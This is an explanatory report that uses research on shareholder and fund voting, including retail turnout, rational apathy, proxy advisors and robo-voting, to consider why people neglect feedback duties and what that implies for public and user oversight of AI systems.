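# Why people neglect duties to give feedback, and what this means for public oversight of AI

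## Shareholder votes and requests for input on AI: the background

A feedback duty is an obligation or standing expectation, legal or social, to give a judgement that someone else's decision depends on. Jurors have one, as do scientists who have agreed to referee a paper and fund managers when a company in the fund's portfolio holds an election. People often neglect such duties. Many stay silent or let somebody else answer, and some approve things they have not read. This matters for artificial intelligence because developers and lawmakers now look to users, the people whom AI systems affect and the public at large to help judge or steer how those systems behave. Such arrangements are called participatory AI oversight, and they cannot work unless people respond. Records of whether people respond are sparse for AI but much better for shareholder voting, where companies have counted votes for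 decades.

### How a shareholder vote works

A share is a part of a company's ownership and normally carries one vote, so someone with a thousand shares has a thousand votes. Most US public companies hold their annual meeting between March and June, according to *Shareholder Voting*, an investor guide from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets. The main business is electing directors, who oversee the managers on the shareholders' behalf. Shareholders also vote on mergers, when there are any, and on executive pay, though the pay vote ("say-on-pay") is only advisory and a board that loses it can leave pay unchanged.

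Shareholders can also put their own proposals on the ballot, such as one asking the company to disclose its political contributions. Most of these proposals lose. Randall reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (2026) that support for them rose to 27.9% in 2026 while their number fell, using data from Broadridge, which handles much of US proxy voting. The number may fall further, because the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposes to scrap the federal rule on such proposals and leave the matter to state law and companies' own governing documents.

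Few shareholders attend the meeting in person. The law lets them vote by proxy, which means authorising someone else, often a member of the company's management, to cast their votes as they direct. The company first sets a record date, and anyone who owns shares on that date may vote. It then sends those shareholders either a notice that the materials are online or a package containing the annual report, a proxy statement explaining the items to be voted on, and a voting form. They can return the completed form by post, or vote by phone or online using a control number.

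Most US investors hold their shares through a broker or bank, "in street name", so they are beneficial owners and do not appear on the company's own register. A beneficial owner receives a voting instruction form instead of a proxy card, and the broker votes as the owner instructs. If the owner sends no instructions, the broker can still vote the shares in certain circumstances, as the SEC explains to investors. A meeting needs a quorum, a minimum proportion of the shares present or represented by proxy, before it can do business, so companies have a practical reason to seek votes even on uncontroversial matters.

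Retail shareholders are individuals who own shares on their own behalf. In *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, Brav, Cain and Zytnick examined US shareholder votes from 2015 to 2017. They found that retail shareholders held an average of 26% of a company's shares, with nearly 38% in the smallest fifth of companies and 16% in the largest fifth. No law requires them to vote, and at the average company only 12% of retail accounts did.

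### Who votes the shares in a fund

Most individuals invest mainly through funds, where they normally get no ballot. A fund pools many people's money and buys shares with it, so the fund is the shareholder, and the firm that manages it usually decides how to vote. An index fund holds shares in the companies on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, in roughly the same proportions as the list. Not having to choose companies keeps fees very low, but it also means the manager cannot sell a company's shares merely because the company is badly run.

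Three firms dominate the business: BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the "Big Three". BlackRock alone managed $15.49 trillion at the end of September 2026, though not all of that is in shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BlackRock profit jumps as resilient markets lift fees* (2026). Together, the three control around 20% of the average S&P 500 company, according to Goswami's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* (2025). In *Mirror Voting* (2026), Hu, Bishop and Partnoy count about a dozen professionals who vote on behalf of millions of savers, although all three firms now let some investors choose a voting policy for their part of the shares (pass-through voting).

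In *Mirror Voting*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarizing their work, the same three scholars estimate that index funds cast roughly a quarter of the votes at the largest American companies. A block's share of the votes can exceed its share of the stock because many other owners do not vote. If 80% of all shares are voted, the average that Brav and colleagues report, a holder of 20% who always votes casts a quarter of the votes.

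An index fund manager need not accept authority to vote a client's shares, according to the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* (December 2026). This contradicts Hu and colleagues, who write that US law "essentially requires" managers to vote. Manager and client can agree that the manager will not vote, will vote only "abstain" so that meetings reach their quorum, or will vote only on specified matters. The SEC also accepts arrangements that let the fund's own investors decide or that copy other shareholders' votes, as Almazora notes in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (2026). A manager who does accept the authority owes the client duties of care and loyalty. Care means understanding what the client wants, investigating enough to avoid voting on materially wrong or incomplete information,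 and voting in the client's best interest. Loyalty means disclosing conflicts of interest and getting the client's informed consent to them.

The SEC had already said in 2019 that a manager may decline the authority to vote, so the disagreement is largely between the rule and managers' habits. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces the habit to a 1988 Labor Department letter and a 2003 SEC rule, after which "we will vote all proxies" slowly became near-universal policy. Daly runs the SEC division that oversees fund managers and dislikes the result, but the description fits Hu and colleagues' observation that managers behaved as though they had to vote, whatever the law strictly required.

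### What a proxy advisor sells

A large asset manager that votes on everything faces tens of thousands of ballots with only a small team to read them. Proxy advisors sell research on the company and the items, recommendations to vote for or against each item, and software that submits the votes, all as a bundle. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market, according to the White House's December 2025 executive order *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*. The order is hostile to both firms, and its charge that they push a political agenda is contentious, but their dominance of the market is not in dispute.

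Glass Lewis (2025) says its clients include more than 1,300 investment managers and pension funds. Its recommendations can follow the firm's own "benchmark" policy or rules the client has chosen, and most of its clients already use a custom or thematic policy. This makes agreement between a fund and its advisor hard to interpret. A fund that always follows the recommendations may be relying on the advisor's judgement, or may have hired the advisor to apply the fund's own rules.

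Glass Lewis plans to replace its single house view with four perspectives from September 2027, according to Cooley's *Glass Lewis Outlines Coming “Multi-Perspective Research” Framework*. The perspectives range from one that gives more leeway to boards with a strong record of returns to one that weighs long-run sustainability risks. The benchmark policy stays for the 2027 voting season. Under either system, a client can study the recommendation before the vote is submitted or let the software submit it unread, a practice critics call robo-voting.

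### Four ways of asking people about AI

AI has no single institution like the shareholder meeting. Requests for people's judgement take four main forms: public consultations and votes, ratings of answers, approval of an agent's actions, and mandated human review.

In a public consultation, a government or an AI developer asks people what rules a system should follow or which uses of it they would accept. It may be an open call for comments, a survey, an online vote on draft rules, or a citizens' jury, in which a small group of laypeople hears evidence and deliberates. Responding is nearly always voluntary, even when a law gives the public a right to comment before a regulator acts. The responses usually do not bind the organiser, even if the organiser calls the exercise a vote.

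*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with twelve people, nine of them practitioners at commercial AI labs, held between September 2022 and January 2023. The study found that public participation in the labs was piecemeal and expensive, and gave participants no decision-making power. The sample is small and the interviews are now old, and several developers have run larger exercises since. But the researchers recruited partly among people with a known interest in participatory AI, who might have been expected to point to successes if they had any.

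Groves and colleagues draw on Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", a scale devised for public planning. Its eight rungs rise from manipulation, through consultation and partnership, to citizen control. A later version for data and AI has five levels: informing people, consulting them, involving them, collaborating with them and empowering them to decide. A consumer survey counts as consulting, while a citizen-led governance board would count as empowering. There are few examples in commercial AI at that end of the scale.

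Ratings are smaller requests and far more frequent. A chatbot's developer puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, or shows two answers and asks which is better. Ordinary users are free to ignore these requests, but developers also pay contractors to compare answers. No single rating is binding, but developers may pool the ratings and use them in training. Typically, they fit a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that this model scores highly. A rater can thus affect how the chatbot treats other people later, usually without learning whether the rating made a difference.

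An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or spending money, as well as answer questions. Many agents pause before a risky step and prompt the user for permission, on terms set by the developer and sometimes the user's employer. The user rarely has a legal duty to answer but is strongly expected to, because the work waits for an answer and the developer relies on the user to catch mistakes. If the software works as designed, the answer is binding, since a refusal stops the action. But the user decides only about individual actions, such as a deletion or a payment, and has no say in how the developer builds the agent. On many systems, the user can also approve a whole class of actions in advance, after which the agent no longer prompts for them.

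Under mandated human review, a law, a regulator or an employer's policy requires a person to check an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a bank employee might check a model's proposed refusal of credit, or a recruiter might look over an automated ranking of applicants. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, including many recruitment tools. EU data protection law separately gives people who face certain fully automated decisions a right to human intervention. The same review can therefore be a right for the applicant and a duty for the organisation, which passes the duty on to an employee. Some reviewers have the authority to overturn the output, while others can only record a concern for a superior to consider.

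### Why shareholder voting is a useful comparison

These arrangements vary widely in how strongly they oblige people to give feedback. A fund manager with voting authority has a legal duty to exercise judgement for the client, and in many cases an organisation that must review an AI system's output also has a legal duty to exercise judgement. Nobody can compel a retail shareholder to vote or a user to read an approval prompt, but companies need votes to fill their boards and developers count the prompt as a safeguard, so both make decisions that assume people will respond. The expectation of a response is weakest for a thumbs-up button.

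Shareholder voting offers researchers a long record. Hu and colleagues drew on about 645,000 ballot items at 9,451 companies from 2005 to 2025, and Brav and colleagues followed anonymous individual voters across companies over three years. Researchers can also estimate each voter's stake by multiplying the number of shares by the price, then test whether people with more to lose vote more often. Regulators have repeatedly changed the rules on what brokers may do with the shares of clients who don't respond and on the duties managers have when they vote, so researchers can compare behaviour before and after. Nothing similar exists yet for AI, where consultations are mostly one-off events and the companies that run the systems hold the records of ratings and approvals.

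Three differences could undermine the comparison, the most obvious being money. Shareholders gain when the company does well, so they have a financial reason, however small, to vote for whatever helps it. Someone who answers a consultation on AI may care a great deal about the result but usually has no financial stake in it, and may take part out of curiosity, civic feeling or anger. A finding that turnout rises with the size of a shareholding might therefore have no counterpart in AI consultations.

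Shareholder votes are also mostly binding, whereas most input on AI is only advisory. A merger that needs shareholders' approval does not go ahead without it. There are exceptions on both sides, since say-on-pay votes and many shareholder proposals are advisory, and refusing an AI agent's request does settle something. But if people answer because they expect the answer to count, their behaviour in binding votes may be a poor guide to how they respond to consultations whose organisers can ignore them.

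The remaining difference is who bears the result. When a shareholder votes badly or doesn't vote, any loss is shared by all the company's owners, whereas a user who lets an agent delete the wrong folder loses that folder. This might make users more careful than shareholders, in which case the evidence from company meetings would overstate how neglectful users are likely to be. The argument is weaker when the agent's action affects someone else, such as a person who receives a message sent in the user's name and had no chance to refuse.

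## Why most small shareholders do not vote

A shareholder with a few thousand dollars in a large company has a good reason not to vote. Reading the material takes time, and her vote will almost certainly change nothing. Not voting because the effort outweighs the expected benefit is usually called rational apathy. The idea comes from the study of political elections, and it explains a good deal about who votes at company meetings. It is less useful for explaining why some small shareholders do vote, as the owners of about seven million accounts did at least once between 2015 and 2017.

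### The turnout calculation

Anthony Downs posed the problem for political elections in 1957, and in 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave it the form that Brav and colleagues apply to shareholders. A person votes if

*pB* + *D* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that her vote is pivotal, meaning it turns a defeat for her side into a win. *B* is what she gains if her side wins instead of losing, and *C* is the burden of voting, mostly time and trouble. *D* is any satisfaction she gets from voting itself, such as the feeling of having done a duty or the pleasure of telling a board what she thinks of it. She multiplies *B* by *p* because she gets the benefit anyway if her side wins without her vote. She counts *D* in full because she gets it every time she votes.

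Suppose she owns $5,000 of shares in a company worth $40 billion, and a proposal on the ballot would raise the company's value by 1%. If it passes, her shares gain $50, so *B* is $50. If her chance of being pivotal is one in a million, *pB* is $0.00005, or a two-hundredth of a cent. Reading about the proposal takes her 20 minutes. If she values her time at $30 an hour, *C* is $10, which is 200,000 times *pB*.

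Only very large changes to these numbers would make *pB* cover the $10. She would need a one-in-five chance of being pivotal or, at the original odds, a holding of $1 billion. So she should vote only if voting itself gives her about $10 worth of satisfaction. The same reasoning implies that hardly anyone should vote in a large election when *D* is zero, yet many people do. Political scientists call this the paradox of voting.

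She could skip the reading and tick the boxes in a minute, which would cost her only 50 cents. That is still 10,000 times *pB*, but a mild sense of duty might outweigh that cost. A *D* large enough to make her vote may therefore be too small to make her read, so high turnout does not prove that voters examined anything.

### Leaving it to the others

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave a related reason for staying silent. He considered groups whose members all benefit from something whether or not they helped to obtain it. The burden of a member's effort falls entirely on her, but she receives only a small share of what it brings to the group, so in a large group she is tempted to free-ride, that is, to leave the work to others.

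In the example, the proposal is worth $400 million to the shareholders as a group, so a one-in-a-million chance of securing it is worth $400 to them. Her 20 minutes cost $10, so the group would gain by paying her to read and vote, provided that the reading leads her to the right answer. But she owns about one eight-millionth of the company, so her share of the $400 is the same two-hundredth of a cent.

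People can free-ride even when their own effort is certain to matter. Suppose a small shareholder could expose and defeat a ruinous merger with a week of research. The research would take $1,200 worth of her time and save the shareholders hundreds of millions of dollars, but her own share of the savings would be about $50.

The calculation changes if she cares about other people's gains. Brav and colleagues allow for this by letting *B* include benefits to society when a shareholder gives them some weight. Someone who valued each dollar gained by other shareholders at three cents would count the $400 as $12 and vote. Few people care that much about their fellow shareholders in a $40 billion company. More might care that much about the patients or job applicants whom an AI system affects, which is one reason to be careful about applying the shareholder's calculation to AI oversight without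 adjusting it.

### The same sum for an AI answer

A user asked to rate a chatbot's answer faces a smaller version of the problem. Suppose a click takes five seconds, or about four cents of her time, and has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to better training that would make the chatbot worth $5 a year more to her. The expected benefit, *pB*, is then $0.000005, and the click costs about 8,000 times as much.

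These figures are invented. A rating is pooled with others and at most shifts the trained model very slightly, so it is not quite "pivotal" in the way a deciding vote is. The conclusion still holds, because a certain gain of a millionth of $5 has the same expected value as a one-in-a-million chance of $5.

A moment's gratitude or annoyance is enough to outweigh a cost of four cents. But spending ten minutes checking an answer about a tax rule against a reliable source would cost her $5, a million times *pB*. On this reasoning, people will mostly rate what they can judge at a glance. The exception is a user who checks an answer for her own sake because she is about to rely on it. Rating it then takes only a click, and the developer gets a careful judgement.

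### What 46 million accounts did

Retail shareholders do not publish their votes, so for a long time nobody could test the theory on them. Brav and colleagues obtained the records from Broadridge under a confidentiality agreement. The records cover 46 million US accounts and 17,937 meetings of 6,782 companies. For each account at each meeting, the researchers could see the number of shares, the owner's zip code, and whether and how the owner voted on each item. The records do not identify people, so a woman with her own account and a joint one with her husband appears as two accounts.

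Most of the accounts were small. The median account held shares in two companies, worth about $13,000 in total. The median stake was 0.13 millionths of the company, almost the same as the stake of the shareholder in the example.

At the average meeting, retail shareholders voted 32% of their shares, but only 11% of accounts voted (12% in another version of the paper). The two figures differ so much because the larger accounts vote more often and own most of the shares. Brav and colleagues sorted the accounts into fifths by value and counted how often each group used its chances to vote:

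| Accounts by value | Average value | Ballots cast, as % of chances to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | $588 | 3% |
| Second fifth | $4,077 | 5% |
| Third fifth | $13,131 | 7% |
| Fourth fifth | $39,814 | 9% |
| Largest fifth | $649,064 | 15% |

Turnout rises at every step, as the theory predicts. But owners of accounts in the top group, averaging nearly $650,000 in shares, ignored 85% of their ballots. Only 7 million of the 46 million accounts were used to vote even once in the three years.

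### Stake, benefit and cost

People with large holdings differ from people with small ones in many ways besides the money they have at stake, so Brav and colleagues made comparisons both between accounts and within them. Among accounts at the same meeting, one with twice the stake was 1.8 percentage points more likely to vote, when typically 8% or 9% of accounts voted. Within a single portfolio, an investor was only 0.3 to 0.6 points more likely to vote at a company where she held twice the stake. An investor who doubled her holding in a company she already owned became about 0.6 points more likely to vote there. Most of the gap between large and small holders therefore seems to come from other differences between them, and perhaps a third from the size of their stakes.

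Differences between investors also account for most of the variation in who votes. A model based on the meeting and the size of the stake explains 4% of that variation, while one with a separate term for each investor in each year explains 79%. Part of this increase would appear whatever caused the votes, because the median account holds only two companies and a separate term will fit two decisions fairly well. Even so, it looks as though some people vote their shares and most do not, and the particular ballot makes only a modest difference.

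Retail shareholders turn out most for votes on mergers. They voted 46% of their shares on mergers and acquisitions, and 18% of accounts took part. Companies call special meetings outside the annual round for a particular decision. Brav, Cain and Zytnick estimate in the *Online Appendix* to *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* that the share of accounts voting was nearly five percentage points higher at special meetings than at annual meetings when the same investor had both to consider.

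The three also conclude that retail shareholders vote more when a company does badly and needs watching, but the effect is tiny, and much smaller than that of a merger. By the appendix's estimates, when a company's return on assets is one standard deviation below the average, about 0.2 percentage points more of its retail accounts vote. The past year's share-price return makes no clear difference.

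The study's best evidence is about the effort of voting, because here Brav and colleagues had something close to an experiment. Companies choose whether to mail shareholders the full package or only the one-page notice. Shareholders who have asked for paper or email get what they asked for, so a change in company policy affects only those who never expressed a preference. The researchers compared shareholders who had expressed a preference with those who had not, before and after the switch, at companies that switched and companies that did not. Turnout in the groups had moved in parallel before the switch. When companies went from the notice to the full package, turnout among the shareholders affected rose from about 6% of accounts to 10%. Switching the other way reduced it from about 9% to 6%.

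The full package contains both information and an easy way to reply, and either might have made the difference. Under SEC rules, shareholders who get only the notice must ask for the full package before they can vote by post or telephone. The switch to a notice cut voting by 45 percentage points among shareholders who had voted by post or telephone the year before. It did not change voting among those who had voted online, although they also lost the printed information, so the means of replying made the difference.

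Everyone in that comparison had voted a year earlier, so they were hardly apathetic. They could still vote if they went to a website or requested the paper materials. That is a real obstacle for people without a computer, whom the records do not identify. For everyone else it takes a few minutes, worth perhaps a dollar or two of their time. The full package raised turnout by an average of 3.2 percentage points, about as much as a 32-fold increase in an investor's stake would.

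### Voting with no chance of deciding anything

Some shareholders vote even though they own too little to expect any meaningful gain from it. Among accounts holding less than a billionth of the company, 2.7% voted, compared with 3.4% of those holding between a billionth and a hundred-millionth, and 9.1% of those holding between a ten-millionth and a millionth. Excluding meetings with close results barely changed these rates. Brav and colleagues infer that for some people the satisfaction of voting outweighs the effort, even in company elections, where few would see voting as a civic duty.

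When a single institution owns more than half of a company's shares, retail votes cannot decide an ordinary majority ballot, so *p* is zero. *pB* is then also zero, however large *B* may be, and under the formula turnout should not rise with the stake. But in the appendix, Brav and colleagues estimate that turnout at these companies rose from about 2% of accounts with the smallest stakes to about 10% of those with the largest. The sample covers only 52 meetings, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, the pattern suggests that people overrate their influence, or that *D* itself grows with the stake because someone with more money in a company feels more strongly that owners ought to vote. In either case, a link between stake and turnout does not prove that shareholders are calculating *pB*.

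Habit seems to be part of *D*. Shareholders in counties with a high turnout in the 2016 presidential election were more likely to vote their shares, although a county average is weak evidence about any one person. Turnout was no higher when the ballot included an environmental or social proposal, and very slightly higher when it included a proposal about how the company is governed. If concern for society drove people to vote their shares, the environmental and social proposals should have raised turnout more than the governance ones.

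Abstaining can also be sensible for shareholders who are willing to spend the time voting. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), whose model Brav and colleagues discuss, argue that a voter who knows nothing about the question, and who wants the same outcome as informed voters, should abstain even if voting is free, because her guess might cancel an informed vote. Retail shareholders do vote more when there are indirect signs that they are informed. By the same logic, a user who cannot tell whether a chatbot's legal advice is sound helps the developer by not rating it. In such cases, low turnout is a sign that the organiser has asked people who cannot answer the question.

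### How large and small holders vote

The votes of retail shareholders vary with company performance, although commentators have often assumed that those who vote back management by reflex or choose at random. At annual meetings, 42% of the accounts that voted opposed management on at least one item. Average support for management was 85.5%, and opposition rose by 1.6 percentage points when a company's share-price return was one standard deviation below average. An individual investor also opposed management more often at the worse performers in her own portfolio, by about 0.9 percentage points. Those who voted against directors were more likely than others to have sold their shares by the following year.

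These movements are small, but retail voters responded to share-price returns more strongly than mutual funds did. When the proxy advisor ISS opposed management, however, funds' support for management fell by about 51 percentage points, while retail shareholders' support fell by less than two. Brav and colleagues conclude that retail shareholders "can and do provide meaningful feedback". That seems fair for the one account in nine that votes, but these results don't show what feedback the other eight would give.

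There are signs that shareholders who do not vote would vote differently from those who do. The appendix splits accounts at the median value and compares how the two halves voted on shareholder proposals. On environmental and social questions, owners of the larger accounts voted about a quarter of their shares, while owners of the smaller accounts voted 6%. Of the shares that owners of smaller accounts did vote, 30% supported environmental proposals and 35% supported social ones, compared with 14% and 15% for the larger accounts.

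Brav and colleagues suggest that investors oppose such proposals when their own money is at stake. That may be right, though large and small holders could as easily differ in age or politics. Larger holders have more influence on the result both because they vote more often and because each share carries a vote. Among the retail accounts that voted on environmental proposals, 24% were in favour, but weighted by shares, support was only 13%. People who seldom voted were also more favourable than regular voters, by 20% to 13% on environmental questions, which hints that people who never vote may be more favourable still.

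Institutions used to support environmental and social proposals far more than retail shareholders did, but the two groups now support them at similar rates. According to Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* (2025), institutional support fell from 40.4% of the shares voted in 2021 to 14.8% in 2025, while retail support fell from 17.9% to 15.8%.

### Turnout today

Turnout has fallen since Brav and colleagues' data ended. Retail shareholders voted 28.0% of their shares in the 2025 season, the lowest in nine years, compared with 30.1% in 2021. Institutions voted 76.6%, down from 83.0%. Broadridge bases these numbers on shares held through brokers and banks, at annual meetings between January and June. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) gives rates of about 30% for retail shareholders and 77% for institutions.

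Turnout seems to have changed little in the 2026 season. Randall, citing Broadridge's latest data, reports that retail shareholders owned 6 billion more shares than a year earlier and voted 2 billion more. They therefore voted one additional share for every three they added, slightly above 28%, which would have raised the overall rate by a fraction of a percentage point. These percentages all measure shares, not accounts. If the relationship between the two is the same as in 2015 to 2017, only about one retail account in ten votes.

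Institutions have larger stakes and staff to do the reading, and their managers have long felt bound to vote. But the effort of voting can outweigh the benefit for them too. Broadridge attributes the decline in institutional turnout mainly to smaller institutions voting less, particularly at small companies. The sum at stake there is modest, but the reading takes about as long as for a large company.

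### Whether apathy can change

Some legal scholars, including Sergio Gramitto Ricci and Christina Sautter, argue that small investors' apathy is a response to circumstances rather than a fixed trait. On their view, it should recede as voting becomes easier and small investors' votes carry more weight.

The evidence supports the claim that the effort of voting deters small shareholders. Whether they received a voting form in the post changed turnout by several percentage points. Participation also varied with the type of vote. Shareholders who voted at least once, but no more than half the time, cast 53% of their possible votes on mergers and 22% in elections of directors, so a fixed disposition does not explain when they vote.

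The evidence that people vote because they might affect the result is weaker. People vote even at companies where one owner controls the result, and doubling an investor's stake barely changes how likely she is to vote. Small shareholders might still respond to a visible chance of winning together, even if they don't respond to the imperceptible change in odds from owning a few more shares. The records from 2015 to 2017 can't settle this, because retail shareholders mostly voted without knowing what the others were doing.

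Technology alone also seems unlikely to solve the problem. Kastiel and Nili, whose 2016 study Brav and colleagues cite, found that overall shareholder turnout stayed roughly constant over two decades of technical and legal changes, many of them meant to help small investors vote. In 2026, shareholders cast over 96% of voted shares electronically, and electronic delivery to retail holders reached a record, according to Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings*. Yet retail turnout had just been at its lowest in nine years.

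An annual meeting described in the appendix, held by a large, unnamed company with 1.76 million retail accounts, may help to explain this. Holders who had asked for paper voted 73% of their shares, those who received an email voted 20%, and those who received the one-page notice voted 7%. People who ask for paper are presumably keener to vote already, so the gap exaggerates the effect of paper. But an email mainly saves the company money. The shareholder still has to open it, follow the link and work through the ballot, and she can put this off until the meeting has passed.

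So circumstances do affect shareholders' apathy, but only within narrow limits. About nine in ten of the shareholders who had never chosen a delivery method did not vote, even though they had a paper form and several ways to return it. Merger proposals, which can end a company's independent existence, brought out more retail accounts than any other kind of proposal, but 82% of retail accounts still did not vote on them.

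## How a duty to vote led funds to buy voting advice

Fund managers vote far more often than small shareholders, partly because they have long believed that the law requires them to. But this belief could not make their votes well informed. A manager voting at thousands of companies can satisfy a duty to vote by paying a proxy advisor for recommendations and letting the advisor's software submit votes that follow them.

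### What the 2003 rule required

The duty to vote began with pension plans. In 1988 the Labor Department, which supervises company pension plans, said in the Avon Letter that managing a plan's shares includes voting them. It also said the manager must vote solely for the benefit of the plan's members. As Daly remarks, this is hardly controversial.

In 2003 the SEC applied the same principle to the investment advisers it regulates, which are the firms that manage clients' money, not the proxy advisors. Rule 206(4)-6 makes it a fraudulent practice for a firm to vote clients' shares unless it has written policies reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in the clients' best interest. The policies must cover material conflicts between the firm's interests and its clients'. The firm must also describe the policies to clients, give them a copy if they ask, and tell them how to find out how it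 voted. The SEC required firms to keep records of their votes for five years, and on the same day it adopted a separate rule requiring mutual funds to publish their votes.

The duty to vote appears in the explanation the SEC published with the rule, *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers*, as part of the duty of care that a manager owes after accepting authority to vote. The rule itself does not order anyone to vote or mention proxy advisors. The SEC said that a manager that missed some votes would not necessarily breach its duty, and that not voting might serve the client best when a vote cost more than it was worth. Its example was a foreign company where voting required a translator or a trip abroad. But a manager could not neglect the task or meet its duty "by merely refraining from voting".

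A manager could also acquire the duty by default. If the contract gave the manager general discretion over the client's investments and did not mention voting, the SEC inferred that the manager had authority to vote. A manager who did not want to vote had to say so in the contract.

The law therefore required managers with voting authority to take voting seriously, but allowed them to skip votes that were not worth the expense. Most adopted a policy of voting on everything, which Daly says they justified with the slogan "votes have value". This was more than the SEC had asked for, but a cautious lawyer would probably have recommended it, because a manager who votes on every item never has to defend a missed vote to an SEC examiner.

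### How following advice became a defence

The SEC's main worry in 2003 was conflicts of interest. Suppose a manager runs the pension plan of a company whose executives want shareholders to approve their pay. The manager might lose the pension business by voting against them. The SEC accepted several ways of handling such conflicts. The manager could tell the client about the conflict and get consent, or suggest that the client hire someone else to decide how to vote. The manager could also follow a voting policy set in advance, if it left little discretion, or adopt a policy of voting as an independent third party recommended.

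Following a proxy advisor was the most convenient of these options, because the advisor has a recommendation ready for each item. Asking for consent takes time, and the SEC acknowledged that policies written in advance are often too general to settle a particular vote.

In December 2003 Egan-Jones, a small proxy advisor, asked the SEC's staff whether an advisor still counts as independent if it also earns consulting fees from the companies whose ballots it analyses. The staff replied the following May, in the SEC's *Egan-Jones Proxy Services* (2004), that such fees alone generally would not disqualify it, and that a recommendation from a truly independent firm "may cleanse the vote" of the manager's conflict. They also told managers to check first that the advisor was competent and impartial, and to find out about its dealings with the company, including how much the company paid it. In September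 2004 ISS asked how a manager could judge an advisor's impartiality, and the staff answered in the SEC's *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc* (2004).

According to Hamilton (2013), Harvey Pitt, who chaired the SEC when it adopted the rule, expected managers to set out a voting policy so that people could later see how well they had followed it. In Pitt's view, the Egan-Jones letter instead suggested to managers worried about conflicts of interest that their policy could be to get an advisor's views and vote accordingly. Daly concedes that the letters gave managers "something of a road map", and that the SEC was slow to react when managers began to use advisors in the same way for ordinary votes, where they had no conflict.

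Regulators did not create the business, though. ISS opened in 1985, three years before the Avon Letter and 18 years before the SEC's rule, when hostile takeovers were making shareholder votes more important. Managers also had a reason unrelated to conflicts of interest to buy advice.

### The price of reading

The SEC estimated that documenting a voting policy, as the rule requires, would take a firm only ten hours a year. Reading the ballots takes far longer. Vanguard voted on nearly 169,000 separate items in 2018, according to *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog by the economists John Matsusaka and Chong Shu.

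Vanguard can afford to employ people to do this, but a small manager may not be able to. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small manager has $1 billion in an index fund that holds 3,000 companies. If each company puts ten items to a vote and each item takes ten minutes, the manager needs 5,000 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that costs $500,000, which is all the manager earns from an annual fee of 0.05%. Better votes might make the companies slightly more valuable, but rival index funds that hold the same companies would gain as much without doing any of the work. A manager that competes on low fees would therefore look for a cheaper way to decide how to vote.

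An advisor can spread the cost of one analysis over hundreds of clients. Matsusaka and Shu argue in *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?* (2022) that buying advice can be rational even for a fund that doesn't care whether the advice is good. The fund's votes almost never decide anything, and it owns so little of each company that it would gain almost nothing if they did. But the advice helps the fund satisfy the SEC, and it comes bundled with software that transmits thousands of votes. The software alone may be worth the money.

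If this is right, we would expect small fund managers to rely on advisors most, because they have about as many ballots as large managers but less revenue to pay for reading them. The US Government Accountability Office reported this pattern in 2007 in *Corporate Shareholder Meetings*.

A bank that must have a person check thousands of an AI system's credit decisions has a similar incentive. Recording that somebody approved each decision costs much less than giving that person enough time to disagree, and a regulator who looks only at the records may not notice if the person lacked that time.

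### How many funds follow their advisor

In a 2015 study of mutual funds, Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found that more than a quarter relied almost entirely on ISS's recommendations. Funds voted more independently when they had more to gain from research or could do it more cheaply.

Later counts vary, and some come from organisations with a position on the issue. The American Council for Capital Formation, a think tank funded by corporations, counted 82 managers with over $1.3 trillion in assets that voted with ISS 99% of the time. Rose, a law professor at Ohio State University writing for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 114 institutions with $5.01 trillion that voted "in lockstep" with ISS or Glass Lewis in 2020. He included institutions that voted on at least 100 resolutions and agreed with at least 99.5% of one advisor's recommendations.

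The stricter threshold would normally give a smaller total, but Rose's is nearly four times as large. He included clients of both advisors and used a different year. More importantly, he counted only recommendations to vote "for". Most items on company ballots are routine, and an institution that voted for everything would have passed his test without consulting an advisor. A high rate of agreement is also not unusual among managers that do their own research. Vanguard, which says it decides independently, voted with ISS 94% of the time in Rose's data. The $5 trillion also includes all the assets these institutions manage, not just the shares they voted.

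Rose's individual cases are more persuasive, because some institutions disclosed how they used advisors. The Teacher Retirement System of Texas voted with ISS every time, and its policy was to have an advisor "vote proxies as TRS' agent". Sterling Capital Management agreed with Glass Lewis 99.7% of the time and said that following the advisor's guidelines helped it limit conflicts of interest. The SEC's staff had accepted the same reason in 2004.

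Matsusaka and Shu's count for the blog post covers more votes and does not depend on what funds disclose. They examined 65 million votes by 14,582 mutual funds from 2008 to 2021 and identified each fund's advisor from the layout of the form the fund used to publish its votes. They called a fund family (all the funds run by one firm) a robo-voter if it agreed with its advisor, or with the company's management, at least 99% of the time.

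By that definition, a third of fund families were robo-voters in 2021. About 22% of all families followed ISS, 4% followed Glass Lewis and 6% followed management. With a threshold of 99.9%, the total fell to 20%. Most robo-voters were small, and together they cast only about 2% of the votes. Matsusaka and Shu think the true level of automatic voting is higher, because they left out pension funds and could not detect funds that studied a few issues and delegated the rest.

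### Whether advice leads to better votes

A fund that always follows good advice may be serving its clients well. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) tested whether advised funds vote as they would if they had done the research themselves. The test allows for funds that pursue social goals as well as profits.

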